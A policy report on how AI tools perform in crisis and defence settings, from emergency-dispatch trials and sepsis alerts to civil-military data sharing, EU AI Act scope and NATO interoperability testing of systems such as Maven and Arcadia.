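In 2023, analysts at SCSP, an American think tank, expected that checking an AI draft would take far less time than writing one, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Many of the Swedish officers found checking too slow. Both can be right, depending on the task, and a simple calculation shows where the limit lies:

time with the tool = *g* + *n* × *v* + *e* × *f*

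Here *g* is the time needed to instruct the tool and get a draft, *n* is the number of statements to check, and *v* is the time per check. The draft contains *e* errors, and each takes *f* minutes to correct.

Suppose an officer needs 120 minutes to write a movement order for an allied convoy by hand, including reading the sources and checking the result. An AI tool produces a draft in 10 minutes. The draft contains 40 statements about routes, times and units, of which five are wrong, and each error takes six minutes to correct. Drafting and correction take 40 minutes, so the tool saves time only if checking takes less than 80 minutes, an average of two minutes per statement.

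| Time per check | Total checking time | Total time with the tool | Compared with 120 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 40 minutes saved |
| 2 minutes | 80 minutes | 120 minutes | No difference |
| 3 minutes | 120 minutes | 160 minutes | 40 minutes lost |

An officer who needs three minutes per check can still finish early by checking fewer statements. Checking 20 statements chosen at random brings the job to about 85 minutes but leaves, on average, half of the errors in the order. A trial that recorded only the finishing time would show a saving of 35 minutes.

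Checking for omissions takes more time. If the draft leaves out a weight limit on a bridge, the officer won't discover this by comparing each statement with its source. The officer has to read the sources as well, and if this takes another 40 minutes, using the draft saves no time even when each statement takes only one minute to check.

Checking a draft is quickest when the person already knows what it should say. At Fort Polk, the planners had just explained their own plan aloud, so a wrong phase line stood out. An officer reading a summary of an unfamiliar manual has to look up much more. The German tool showed the passages it had used, which makes checking easier.

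The result also depends on whether we count elapsed time or staff time. If four people share the two-minute checks equally, the convoy order is ready in 60 minutes but still takes 120 minutes of staff time. The 23 hours at Fort Polk are elapsed time for a whole staff, so they don't measure how many working hours the tools saved.

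## What do civil authorities use AI for in a crisis, and how well does it work?

Civil authorities deal repeatedly with storms, floods and emergency calls, which leave long records for software to learn from, and it usually becomes clear later whether a forecast or diagnosis was right. This makes civil tools easier to test than tools for planning battles, and researchers have run randomised trials of two civil tools on real emergency calls.

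### The main uses

Early warning is among the most mature uses of AI. Conventional weather models calculate forecasts from the laws of physics, while machine-learning models learn from past weather how conditions tend to develop. According to SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, the machine-learning models are in many cases more accurate, including on the tracks of tropical cyclones. Conventional models are often better at forecasting events unlike any in past records, so combining the two can help. A flood warning also needs a forecast of which streets the water will reach, and that forecast can be badly wrong if the data on levees, drains and buildings are out of date.

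Image-recognition software sorts satellite and drone pictures for damage assessment much faster than people can, but civil protection services still mostly look at the raw drone footage themselves. A satellite image shows how far a flood extends, but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used a system called ORCHID, which combined satellite images with reports from the public and drafted plans for responders to refine. SAPEA credits ORCHID with helping to save lives, but gives no count and no comparison with a response without it.

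Demand forecasting estimates how many beds, generators or stockpiled supplies a place will need. If 50 people in an emergency department each have a 20 per cent chance of admission, the hospital should expect to need about ten beds. COVID-19 disrupted such estimates. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes an admission model by Duckworth and colleagues that became worse at ranking patients by likelihood of admission, although another measure of its performance improved. Because the pattern of admissions had changed, a hospital could have concluded that the model was getting better or worse, depending on which measure it used.

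Translation software can put public warnings into more languages, and chatbots can answer residents' questions. SAPEA describes the research on language models in crises as sparse. A duty officer can't check an evacuation order written in a language they don't read. Mistakes also get through in English. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* reports that in autumn 2026 a county emergency manager in the United States published an incorrect graphic, made with a chatbot, of where Hurricane Isaias might bring high winds to the Alabama coast. Most American emergency agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but experts told Grist that its use is probably already widespread.

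### Recognising a cardiac arrest by telephone

The best evidence is for emergency-call triage. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that analyses 112 calls for signs of cardiac arrest. One model turns the speech into text, and a second calculates the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far, updating it every second. If the probability passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a doctor. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gives no reasons for its alerts.

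*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When machine-learning software detected a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alert did not make recognition any faster.

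The software detected 85.0 per cent of cardiac arrests across all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. But the trial compared only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers were already good at recognising those cases, so there was little room to improve.

False alarms were another problem. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls involved a relevant cardiac arrest. The software wrongly flagged just 2.6 per cent of the other calls, but that produced more than 4,000 false alerts, compared with roughly 940 correct ones. Fewer than one alert in five was right, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 arrests that they missed, but they would also have sent out ambulances 1,519 more times, or about 28 times for each extra arrest recognised. A city with ambulances to spare might accept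 that. The software also failed to process a quarter of all calls because of downtime, even though it was peacetime and no one was attacking the network.

### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

A Swedish tool supports a different decision: which patient should get the next ambulance when several are waiting. A nurse records the caller's answers to standard questions and types notes. The software converts these into 2,367 variables, including words, word pairs, answers, age and time of day. A model made of many small decision trees then estimates the probability of four outcomes and combines them in a weighted score:

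risk score = 4 × P(abnormal first assessment) + 2 × P(transport with lights and sirens) + P(treatment by the ambulance crew) + P(hospital admission or death)

The first assessment covers the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness. Only admissions within 72 hours and deaths within 30 days count.

In an invented example, patient A has probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, for a score of 2.3. Patient B has 0.15, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.60, for a score of 2.1. The tool recommends A, even though B is more likely to need treatment and a hospital bed. With equal weights it would recommend B, so the choice of weights affects who waits. The developers chose them to make the score behave like an established measure of how ill a patient is.

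The screen marks the patient with the highest score, in red if the model's confidence is high and in orange if it is low. The dispatcher consults the nurses and decides. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in Uppsala and Västmanland between 2021 and 2024, in 1,245 situations where low-priority patients were competing for an ambulance. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to a patient whose vital signs later proved to be the worst or tied for worst.

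| How the ambulance was assigned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Random choice (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |

The gain is about one more correct decision in every 17. That is small, but it nearly doubles the dispatchers' margin over random choice. The statistical support is weak. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations, partly to fit a doctoral thesis, and the result is borderline significant. They acknowledge that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could determine whether it is significant.

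Dispatchers followed the tool's recommendation 81 per cent of the time, but they made little use of the colours that showed when it was more reliable. The patient marked in red was the most seriously ill in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 67.4 per cent for orange. Dispatchers followed red and orange recommendations almost equally often, at 81.7 and 80.3 per cent, so their trust was poorly calibrated to the tool's reliability.

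The researchers also retrained the model in December 2021 after monitoring suggested that its performance might be slipping. Maintaining the model this way requires a steady supply of new data on patient outcomes, which a region at war might struggle to collect. Singapore, another country with a total defence policy, has a comparable ambulance model, but *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services* presents it as a proof of concept.

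### What the European review found, and why war is different

The Commission's Emergency Response Coordination Centre requested the SAPEA review, which a small group of experts wrote in less than six months and published in December 2025. They chose not to rate individual products, because a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another. Their main conclusion is that AI does best on standardised, data-rich tasks in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It does worst in new situations without suitable training data, in places where local knowledge matters, and in decisions that involve moral trade-offs.

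The dispatch trials support part of this conclusion. Both tools had years of similar calls to learn from, and both found signs that people missed. But the Copenhagen result shows that a tool can do a standardised task well without improving its users' decisions.

Performance is harder to judge when there is no agreed right answer. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking the communes of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability, one that used theory to weigh the indicators and one that derived the pattern from the data. Both used the same data, but many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable under one method ranked among the least vulnerable under the other. A relief agency could send supplies to different places depending on the method it used, and no later measurement would show which method was right.

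War is largely the kind of crisis in which AI does worst. SAPEA names escalating conflict as a possible source of situations with no training data. A Swedish county may have decades of flood records but none of missile strikes on its power grid while refugees arrive and an allied brigade passes through. Data from Ukraine could help, though its power grid, hospitals and geography differ from Sweden's.

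Unlike a flood, an enemy can also react to what the authorities predict. An enemy who learns which roads they consider safe can attack those roads, or plant false reports to mislead them. SAPEA considers human judgement essential for checking information in a conflict, because analysts have to assess whether a source is credible and recognise disinformation.

Many wartime decisions also set one group's needs against another's. A county might have to decide whether the last generator goes to a hospital or a military radar, and past data can't show which choice is right. SAPEA argues that officials should not hand such decisions to AI, which has no mandate to make them.

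Some civil tasks change less in war. Weather still follows the same physics, people still have heart attacks, and satellite images can still show which buildings have collapsed. The legal position may change more. The EU's AI Act classes software that triages emergency calls or sets ambulance priorities as high-risk, which brings requirements on data quality and human oversight. But the Act exempts systems used for military or national security purposes, so those requirements could cease to apply to a tool if a government moved it under a defence mandate.

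### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

A new crisis can quickly overwhelm a tool in daily use, as a hospital alarm system shows. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model for early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a risk score and triggers an alert when the score exceeds a set threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

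| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert each day | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

At the earlier rate of alerts per patient, the smaller number of patients would have triggered about 620 alerts a day. The hospitals got more than twice as many while their staff were facing a new disease.

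Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts from the tool, and the university paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong and colleagues do not report how often staff had treated patients because of an alert before the pause. Pausing the alerts also stopped any that were correct.

The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The figures are firm evidence that the alarm burden grew, but they don't show how much of the growth came from errors. False alarms are also a problem outside pandemics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the share of correct alerts stayed low even when the researchers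 simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours.

In other cases during the pandemic, officials did act on faulty output. Some governments used apps that combined selfies with location data to check whether people were staying in quarantine. Ukraine's app gave users 15 minutes to respond. According to SAPEA, crashes, delays and short deadlines led to false reports of violations, and authorities then carried out checks in person, which the apps were supposed to reduce.

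### What Sweden and its neighbours have

The Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency (MCF) appears to be at an early stage with AI. Its most visible new tool is SE-Alert, a public warning system that the agency says is being introduced from summer 2026, with a nationwide test scheduled for 7 December. SE-Alert uses cell broadcast, which sends a message to every compatible phone in a chosen area. *Nya alarmet i din mobil*, in Dagens PS, doesn't mention AI in its description of the system, and sending these alerts doesn't require it.

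The agency's known AI projects are at the planning or exploratory stage. In February 2025 Jon Gustafsson, its head of critical communication, called AI a crucial component of many future solutions, including a national communication system for total defence that was still in development. AI Sweden's *AI collaboration for enhanced preparedness* (2025) reports that the agency was also exploring real-time translation for working with other countries. Translation could help with host-nation support, where a municipal official may need to agree on a route with a foreign logistics officer.

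In April 2026 Sweden's civil defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar, was recruiting a specialist to run workshops, find practical uses for generative AI and put them into effect. The advertisement, *Specialist inom tillämpad AI* (2026), concerns the agency's own work and doesn't mention a crisis tool already in service. Sweden's county administrative boards (Länsstyrelserna), which coordinate much of the regional response, have also run an exploratory AI project. They published a legal study from the project, which includes a section on automated decision support and a checklist for using chatbots.

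The best-tested Nordic tools, the ambulance tool in Uppsala and Västmanland and the cardiac-arrest alert in Copenhagen, come from health services rather than national civil defence agencies. SAPEA did not make an inventory of products, so readers can't tell from its review which tools the civil defence agencies of Denmark, Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are using, testing or planning.

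## How do military and civil authorities share information and decisions?

No single organisation holds all the data needed to move a large force across a Nordic country. In Sweden, the armed forces plan nationally with other agencies, and regionally with county administrative boards, healthcare regions, municipalities and companies. Agreements and contracts govern this cooperation, according to the planning assumptions of the Swedish Armed Forces and MCF. An AI planning tool would depend on the same agreements for its data.

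### An allied brigade lands at a port

Suppose an allied brigade lands on Sweden's west coast on its way to Finland, and the government has not declared a heightened state of alert, so peacetime law still applies. The brigade needs trains for its heavy vehicles, fuel, hospital beds for any casualties, and priority on the roads. The planning assumptions list the links from the west coast to the Stockholm area among the most important transport routes.

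The table follows the ordinary division of work in Sweden. A real operation would have its own agreements.

| Need | Who holds the data | Who may see it | Who decides in peacetime | What the tool would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade's own requirements | The ally and the Swedish Armed Forces | Staff with clearance | Allied and Swedish commanders | Arrival time, vehicle weights, expected casualties |
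| Rail capacity | The Swedish Transport Administration; train companies | Each company sees its own trains; fewer people see details of weak points | The Transport Administration allocates slots; companies supply wagons and drivers | Free slots, load limits, available wagons |
| Fuel | Oil companies and depot owners | The company, and agencies it reports to | The owner, under a contract | Unsold stock, pumping speed, reserves for ambulances and generators |
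| Hospital beds | The healthcare regions | Regional staff; others may get totals but not patient records | The region | Staffed beds by type, with a forecast and its margin of error |
| Road priority | The Transport Administration, municipalities and police | Roadworks are public; convoy routes are not | Road owners and police | Weight limits, closures, ambulance routes |

Some of the planning is simple arithmetic. If 600 vehicles go by rail and each train carries 30, the brigade needs 20 trains. With eight free slots a day, the move takes two and a half days. If a track fault cuts the slots to five, it takes four. Software can immediately recalculate the whole schedule, but the timetable won't show whether a freight train it would displace is carrying chlorine for a waterworks. Someone at the waterworks or the county administrative board has to supply that information.

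Somebody also has to decide which train goes first. In the decisive phases of a war, the government would ultimately set priorities for civil resources to best support the military, while trying to keep vital services running. Before then, the organisations in the table each make part of the decision. The software could rank the trains, but its ranking would not give anyone the authority to cancel one.

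### Secret plans and ordinary networks

The brigade's arrival time is secret, while the hospital's bed system runs on an ordinary network. If the planning tool runs on a classified military network, it can use the hospital's bed counts, but hospital staff without clearance can't see the resulting plan. If it runs on a civil network, it can't use the arrival time. Harmless data can also become sensitive when combined. An enemy could put together free train slots, a large fuel order and 50 reserved beds to work out where a brigade is heading.

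Swedish law handles such risks through protective security rules. Organisations with security-sensitive work may have to sign security agreements with suppliers and vet the people involved. The Swedish Defence Commission's *interim report on the current state of Sweden's total defence* (2026) calls this work necessary but time-consuming, and a major challenge to rebuilding total defence quickly. The commission wants fewer such agreements. It also wants an inquiry to consider tying clearance to the individual, because vetting now depends on the person's duties. A fuel planner who moves from an oil company to a county administrative board might therefore need vetting again.

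Secrecy affects planning long before an allied force arrives. The Swedish planning assumptions are general so that they don't have to be classified, which leaves each sector to work out the details. Sellevåg and colleagues left a number of classified analyses out of their study of Norway's total defence so that it could be public. A municipality that relies on open documents may therefore know that an allied force could pass through, but not how many vehicles to expect.

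AI can help with paperwork inside a classified network. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) describes AI FELIX, a NATO tool that reads a headquarters' incoming correspondence and recommends who should receive it. NATO says the tool averages 27 seconds per document, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for a person. But it distributes documents within the headquarters, so it does not help a port company that has no access to the network.

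### Data that do not fit together

Unclassified data can also be hard to combine, because organisations may count different things. One region may count every bed, while another counts only beds with staff. An oil company may report everything in its tanks, including fuel it has already sold. Software that adds up such figures will produce a precise but unusable total. The organisations have to agree on what they are counting before AI can help. The allied brigade also has its own technical standards.

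The Swedish Armed Forces want to move towards data-centric command, in which systems process large amounts of data in real time and many of them draw on the same data. The Swedish Defence Commission broadly supports this, but points out that some new public-sector computer systems, including earlier ones in defence, arrived late, performed poorly and cost far more than planned. It wants the government to weigh the investment against other urgent needs, such as ammunition. For the brigade, an agreed list of definitions and a daily spreadsheet might be more useful than a larger system still in development.

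### Companies that own the data

A depot owner may be careful with stock figures because competitors or saboteurs could use them. The owner may also fear blame if the military plans around a figure that later changes. If no contract or law requires the owner to share the data, the armed forces depend on the owner's goodwill.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Central government management of civil defence expansion* (2025) found that in many sectors, Swedish agencies began a more structured dialogue with businesses only towards the end of the period it examined. It identifies food supply as the only sector where the government set tasks and allocated money in the right way, and argues that the government should have done the same in the others. With earlier dialogue, agencies could have begun building real capacity as soon as the new civil defence structure was introduced in 2022 and funding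 rose.

The Defence Commission considers the legal framework for involving companies relatively sound, but it wants the government to consider whether further mandatory legislation should set out their duties. Mandatory reporting would give planners a more dependable supply of data, but companies may do only the minimum. For example, a stock figure that is several days old could satisfy the law but be useless to a convoy.

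### Divided responsibility

The Swedish National Audit Office concluded that the government had not managed the expansion of civil defence effectively enough. Until 2022, agencies in most sectors seem to have concentrated on their own operations, and they found it hard to know what the government expected of them. The government had told them to take total defence into account in their ordinary work, but the requirements were so unclear that agencies gave them little or no weight.

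Funding was part of the problem. Civil defence had no dedicated funding between 2015, when planning resumed, and 2018. Later funding was often temporary, so an agency could receive money one year and lose it the next. Data sharing needs steady funding because somebody has to update registers of fuel depots or bridge limits every year. If the updates stop, an AI tool that uses the register will still give answers, but they will be based on old data.

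The Defence Commission's June 2026 report describes progress since then, but also many of the same gaps. Some essential services still fall outside the sectors into which Sweden divides civil preparedness. The commission says that coordinating agencies need stronger mandates, that municipalities and regions need clearer requirements for supporting the military, and that robust and secure information sharing is essential to total defence. The government's 2026 spring amending budget puts about SEK 1.85 billion towards Rakel Generation 2, a new national communications system. The system could give the organisations a better channel, but they would still have to agree on who puts which data into it.

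The audit office examined how the government had managed the expansion, while the commission's parliamentary members negotiated a text from which several of them dissented in places. Both reports point to unclear responsibilities, and the finding is more convincing because they were produced in different ways.

Once the government declares a heightened state of alert, it can use special laws to requisition vehicles or ration supplies. But allied reinforcements are most useful as a deterrent if they arrive before an attack, when those laws may not apply. The Defence Commission sees reason to consider reviewing the laws, including whether the government should be able to use some of them in a serious peacetime crisis. Allowing this would make it easier to give the brigade priority, but it would also extend wartime powers over private property into peacetime.

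In a December 2022 study, Sellevåg and colleagues reported similar difficulties in Norway. They name three foundations of a good total defence: a resilient society, a shared understanding of the situation across sectors, and the will and ability to support one another. They found that risk awareness fell short and that some areas of preparedness got too little weight. They also found that too little was known about how resilient the total defence would be in different scenarios, and recommended stress tests.

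The Norwegian study also describes a tension between two principles. The principle of responsibility means that whoever runs a service in peacetime also runs it in a crisis, while the principle of cooperation requires everyone to work together. Both are reasonable, but neither determines who gets priority when a civil service and a brigade need the same thing. Norway has a national preparedness system, with a civil half and a military half, that includes agreed procedures for decisions by ministers and some agency heads. Norway has harmonised it with NATO's crisis system. This should speed up decisions at the top, although the planners at the port would still have to find the trains and the fuel.

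### Where the EU AI Act stops

The military exemption in the EU's AI Act covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on use, so the Act can apply to software in a hospital but not to the same software in a military headquarters.

In the port example, the Act would not cover a tool that only schedules military trains, but it would cover software that a region uses to rank emergency patients. It would also cover a shared tool that ranks both civilians and wounded soldiers, because that tool is not exclusively military. The supplier would probably have to meet the civil requirements for the shared tool or make a separate military version.

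It is less clear whether the Act covers the armed forces' use of a civil tool they have taken over. The word "exclusively" suggests that it does not, but Trabucco and Larsen write that civil technology may remain subject to regulation when the military repurposes it. They also argue that hybrid threats, such as sabotage and cyberattacks short of war, make it hard to separate military from civil use. If police officers and soldiers use the same software to watch the port for saboteurs, the police work falls under the Act, but the soldiers' work may not.

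The armed forces could still choose to follow civil standards. Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Denmark assess new AI command systems with ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. AI4DEF, a European defence project with 21 partners from ten countries, has already had to use it. The checklist would give a hospital and a military headquarters some common questions to ask about a shared tool, though it is a self-assessment and no regulator checks the answers.

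### Does decision support need a weapons review?

Military tools outside the AI Act still have to comply with international law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers decision-support systems. Trabucco and Larsen discuss four tests proposed by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska:

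- whether the system could make it harder for a state to comply with the laws of war
- whether it is integral to military decisions
- whether it produces intelligence that a commander can act on
- whether its makers intend it to contribute to harm on the battlefield, directly or indirectly, and it can do so

The rail-scheduling tool is integral to a military decision but only remotely linked to battlefield harm. The case for a review is much stronger for software that uses the port's cameras to identify suspected saboteurs and recommends whom to attack.

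Trabucco and Larsen reply that the testing a military does when it buys a system can address many of Klonowska's concerns. They accept that such testing may check compliance with the laws of war less closely than a formal review would. Their argument works best for a product with a fixed purpose. If the military buys a tool to schedule trains and later connects it to the cameras, the tests done at purchase may provide little evidence about the new use.

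The legal standard for commanders is what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend that Danish commanders learn how a system was trained and tested, and what its risks are. When the data come from a hospital or a port company, commanders would also need to know how good those data are.

### A Danish proposal on access to civil data

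Denmark also expects to receive allied forces on their way to the Baltic Sea region. Section 17 of the Danish Defence Act provides a framework for relations between the military and companies, but Trabucco and Larsen consider it outdated on AI. They want an inquiry into whether Denmark should change the law. In a Danish summary in *AI i kommando- og kontrolsystemer* (2025), they specify that the inquiry should look particularly at securing access to civil data and services in war and extraordinary situations.

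Trabucco and Larsen call for an inquiry and do not offer a draft law. They leave open which data the military could demand, who would approve a request and when the military would have to delete the data. Their report, which they call a starting point, draws on legal analysis and only seven interviews, four of them with Danish military officials and industry representatives.

The hardest choice is when access should begin. Trabucco and Larsen want the armed forces to build a picture of normal activity around critical infrastructure in peacetime, so that they can notice suspicious changes. At a port, this could include how many lorries arrive each night and which boats usually pass the quay. Software can't learn what is normal from data it first receives during an attack, so a law that allowed access only in war would allow it too late for this purpose.

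With earlier access, the military would process data about people who have done nothing suspicious. Trabucco and Larsen acknowledge concerns about data ownership, bias and accountability. They cite the Danish police as a precedent, because parliament passed legislation on surveillance issues before the police introduced a system based on Palantir's technology. A similar law for the armed forces could allow them access only to traffic counts, without names or number plates. That would protect privacy better but make it harder to notice the same van returning every night.

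### When an estimate loses its uncertainty

Better access can also spread errors. Suppose the region's software forecasts 60 free hospital beds for the day after the brigade lands, and its forecasts are typically off by about 15 beds (one standard deviation). The military planning form has room for only one figure, so an officer enters 60. The brigade needs 50 beds, so the plan shows the need as met, even though fewer than 50 could be free.

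If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of having too few beds is

P(beds < 50) = P(Z < (50 − 60) / 15) = P(Z < −0.67) ≈ 0.25,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The plan therefore has a one-in-four chance of failing on hospital beds, but the form shows no sign of it. The staff at the hospital may know that the forecast is unreliable during a flu outbreak, whereas the military planners see only a number from an official source. They may then over-rely on the forecast without knowing that they are using one.

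The risk of a shortfall grows when a plan depends on several such figures. If rail, fuel, beds and roads each have a 90 per cent chance of being sufficient, and the risks are independent, the chance that all four are sufficient is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. In practice the risks are linked, since a power cut could stop trains, fuel pumps and hospital equipment at the same time.

Secrecy can also make the civil forecast wrong. If the region doesn't know that the brigade is counting on 50 beds, it may give them to patients evacuated from another county. Two plans can also rely on the same staff. If some of the nurses who staff the 60 beds must also report to a military medical unit, the region has fewer usable beds than its software predicts. The Defence Commission sees a growing need for clear procedures when two organisations want the same person.

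The Centre for Military Studies' *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), a summary of the Danish report, warns that uneven data quality increases the risk of automation bias. These cases are illustrations, but they fit that concern. In the hospital example, the region could instead report a 90 per cent chance of at least 40 free beds, with the time of the forecast and the assumption that no evacuated patients arrive. The military planner would then see a possible shortfall of ten beds and could call the neighbouring region before the ship docks.

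## How do allied systems exchange data, and where does the exchange fail?

The forecast of free hospital beds lost its margin of error because the military form had room for only one figure. Allied forces lose information in a similar way when they share what their radars detect.

### What a radar track leaves out

A radar picks up echoes, which engineers call plots. Some come from aircraft or drones, others from birds, waves or rain. Software discards echoes it classifies as clutter and turns the rest into tracks, which show where an object is and where it is heading. Link 16, a secure network that NATO's aircraft, ships and air-defence units use to share data in battle, carries tracks but not plots. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' analysis *NATO’s digital arsenal*, raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, when engineers developed Link 16.

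The discarded echoes could have been useful if someone had combined them. In an invented example, there is a 1 in 20 chance that a drone is over a certain stretch of the Baltic, which means odds of 1 to 19. Radars in three countries each receive a faint echo from there, and each echo is six times as likely to come from a drone as from clutter. That figure of six is the likelihood ratio. If the echoes are independent of one another, the ratios multiply:

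odds of a drone = 1/19 × 6 × 6 × 6 ≈ 11.4 to 1

One echo raises the probability of a drone to 24 per cent, two to 65 per cent and three to 92 per cent. If three radars each receive one echo, but report only objects that are more likely than not to be real, all three discard their echoes and the shared picture shows no drone.

Newer software such as Ukraine's Delta can pool raw data from many sensors. This takes far more network capacity, and a country may not want its allies to see exactly how well its radars work. Pooling can also mislead if the radar echoes are not independent, since a single rain cloud could produce several of them.

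### Joining national networks for a mission

A headquarters also needs to exchange maps, orders, reports and chat messages with its allies. Federated Mission Networking (FMN) lets each country keep its own network and connect it to the others for a particular mission. It grew out of problems connecting allied systems in Afghanistan. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven task force, told AFCEA that the effort has gone on for a decade and that progress has been slow and hard.

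The participating countries agree on standards and procedures in advance, and FMN releases them in stages called spirals. Developers build each spiral's requirements into their national systems and test them, ideally before anyone needs them on a mission. For chat, the common standard is XMPP, an open messaging protocol that Terry, in *No more digital islands*, places at the core of FMN. A Swedish officer can write to a Finnish colleague who uses a different chat program, as long as both programs support XMPP.

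Common standards save a great deal of work. If each of NATO's 32 members had one command system and engineers connected every pair separately, they would need 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 links. With a shared standard, they need one adapter per system, or 32 in total. But members have to agree on the standard first, and they upgrade at different speeds. If one country has reached a later spiral (version) of the standard than another, the two can rely only on the functions that both versions support.

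Allied systems also need compatible encryption. Finland and the United States worked for 24 years to make their military command systems compatible, according to AFCEA's *Finland Reaches Milestone With NATO*. Finland could have stopped when it joined NATO, which now supplies its communications security, but it chose to finish the remaining work.

### Labels that travel with the data

Security rules may prevent two connected systems from sharing a particular report. NATO has five classification levels, from unclassified to top secret, and countries add their own limits on who may receive their information. In older systems the network enforces these limits, so anyone with access to the network can often see everything on it.

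The newer approach attaches the limits to each piece of data. NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines the format of a security label, and STANAG 4778 defines how software binds the label to the data. Suppose a Norwegian analyst writes a secret report about a submarine that only Sweden and Finland may receive. The software adds a label with these conditions and binds it to the report cryptographically, so a recipient can detect tampering. A gateway between the networks reads the label, lets the report through to Sweden and Finland, and blocks it for everyone else. *CWIX 2026* (Sommer, 2026) reports that Switzerland tested labelling for its own military gateway in 2026.

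A label controls who may see a report but does not show whether the report is true. Labels are also hard to apply when AI combines sources. If a language model summarises five reports and Sweden may see only four of them, the cautious solution is to withhold the whole summary from Sweden. The model could instead write a separate summary for each country, but the Swedish and Norwegian commanders might then discuss the same situation without realising that one of them has read less about it.

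### What CWIX tests

Countries test these connections at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Engineers connect their systems, run a scenario, fix what fails and try again. The 2026 exercise ran from 8 to 26 June, with more than 4,000 participants. They ran more than 30,000 tests on over 600 systems and other capabilities, according to NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). NATO's communications agency, NCIA (2026), reported more than 25,000 tests a day before the exercise ended, and that timing may explain some of the difference.

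NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026), which leads CWIX, reports that some capabilities worked exactly as intended and others had integration problems, but it doesn't say how many or which ones. Even a pass rate would need careful reading, because the exercise is meant to find such problems, and a system that fails on Monday can pass on Thursday after its developers change it.

The exercise also can't cover every combination of systems. If the 600 capabilities were separate systems, they would form almost 180,000 pairs, and 30,000 tests could cover only about a sixth of them, even if no test repeated a pair. Most of those pairs will never need to exchange data, but two systems that both do well at CWIX could still have trouble exchanging data when they first connect on a mission.

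Passing tests at CWIX is also different from certification. The Turkish company HAVELSAN announced in July that four of its products had passed tests for FMN's Spiral 4. Quwa's *HAVELSAN Clears NATO FMN Spiral 4 Interoperability Tests at CWIX 2026* (2026) calls the products certified in its introduction but then reports that they have entered NATO's certification pipeline.

### Does Maven follow the standards?

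Shortly before CWIX 2026, General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, said that Maven had not integrated the FMN requirements. He offered a French system, Arcadia, as an alternative designed to comply with them. The army has developed Arcadia with companies including Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus and has tried it in exercises in Romania and France. France planned to test it with allies at CWIX, Defense News reported.

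Palantir replied that Maven is "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. It said Maven had proved compliance with two data-security standards that are building blocks of FMN. These are probably the labelling standards STANAG 4774 and 4778, because Colonel Arnel David, who directs the Maven task force, claimed compliance with both the same month, according to Rozouvan. David said his team was still working on final certification "across all FMN milestones". A spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters, SHAPE, called the system compatible and said nations could choose their own systems.

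These statements can all be true, because a system may follow FMN's principles and exchange data with other systems without meeting all of the detailed requirements. If the two building blocks are the labelling standards, they show that Maven can mark and protect data, but not that it can exchange orders or chat messages with Arcadia.

Maven's existing connections to other NATO systems are better evidence that it works in practice. But engineers may have built each connection separately, in which case a country that follows FMN could still need extra work to join. Everyone in the dispute also has a stake in the outcome, since France wants other European countries to adopt Arcadia, Palantir sells Maven, and SHAPE chose it.

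CWIX would have been a good place to settle the question. Rozouvan (2025) reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at the 2025 exercise but not officially test it, for what an official called technical reasons. The official hoped for deeper involvement in 2026, but NATO's public accounts of that year's exercise give no result for either Maven or Arcadia.

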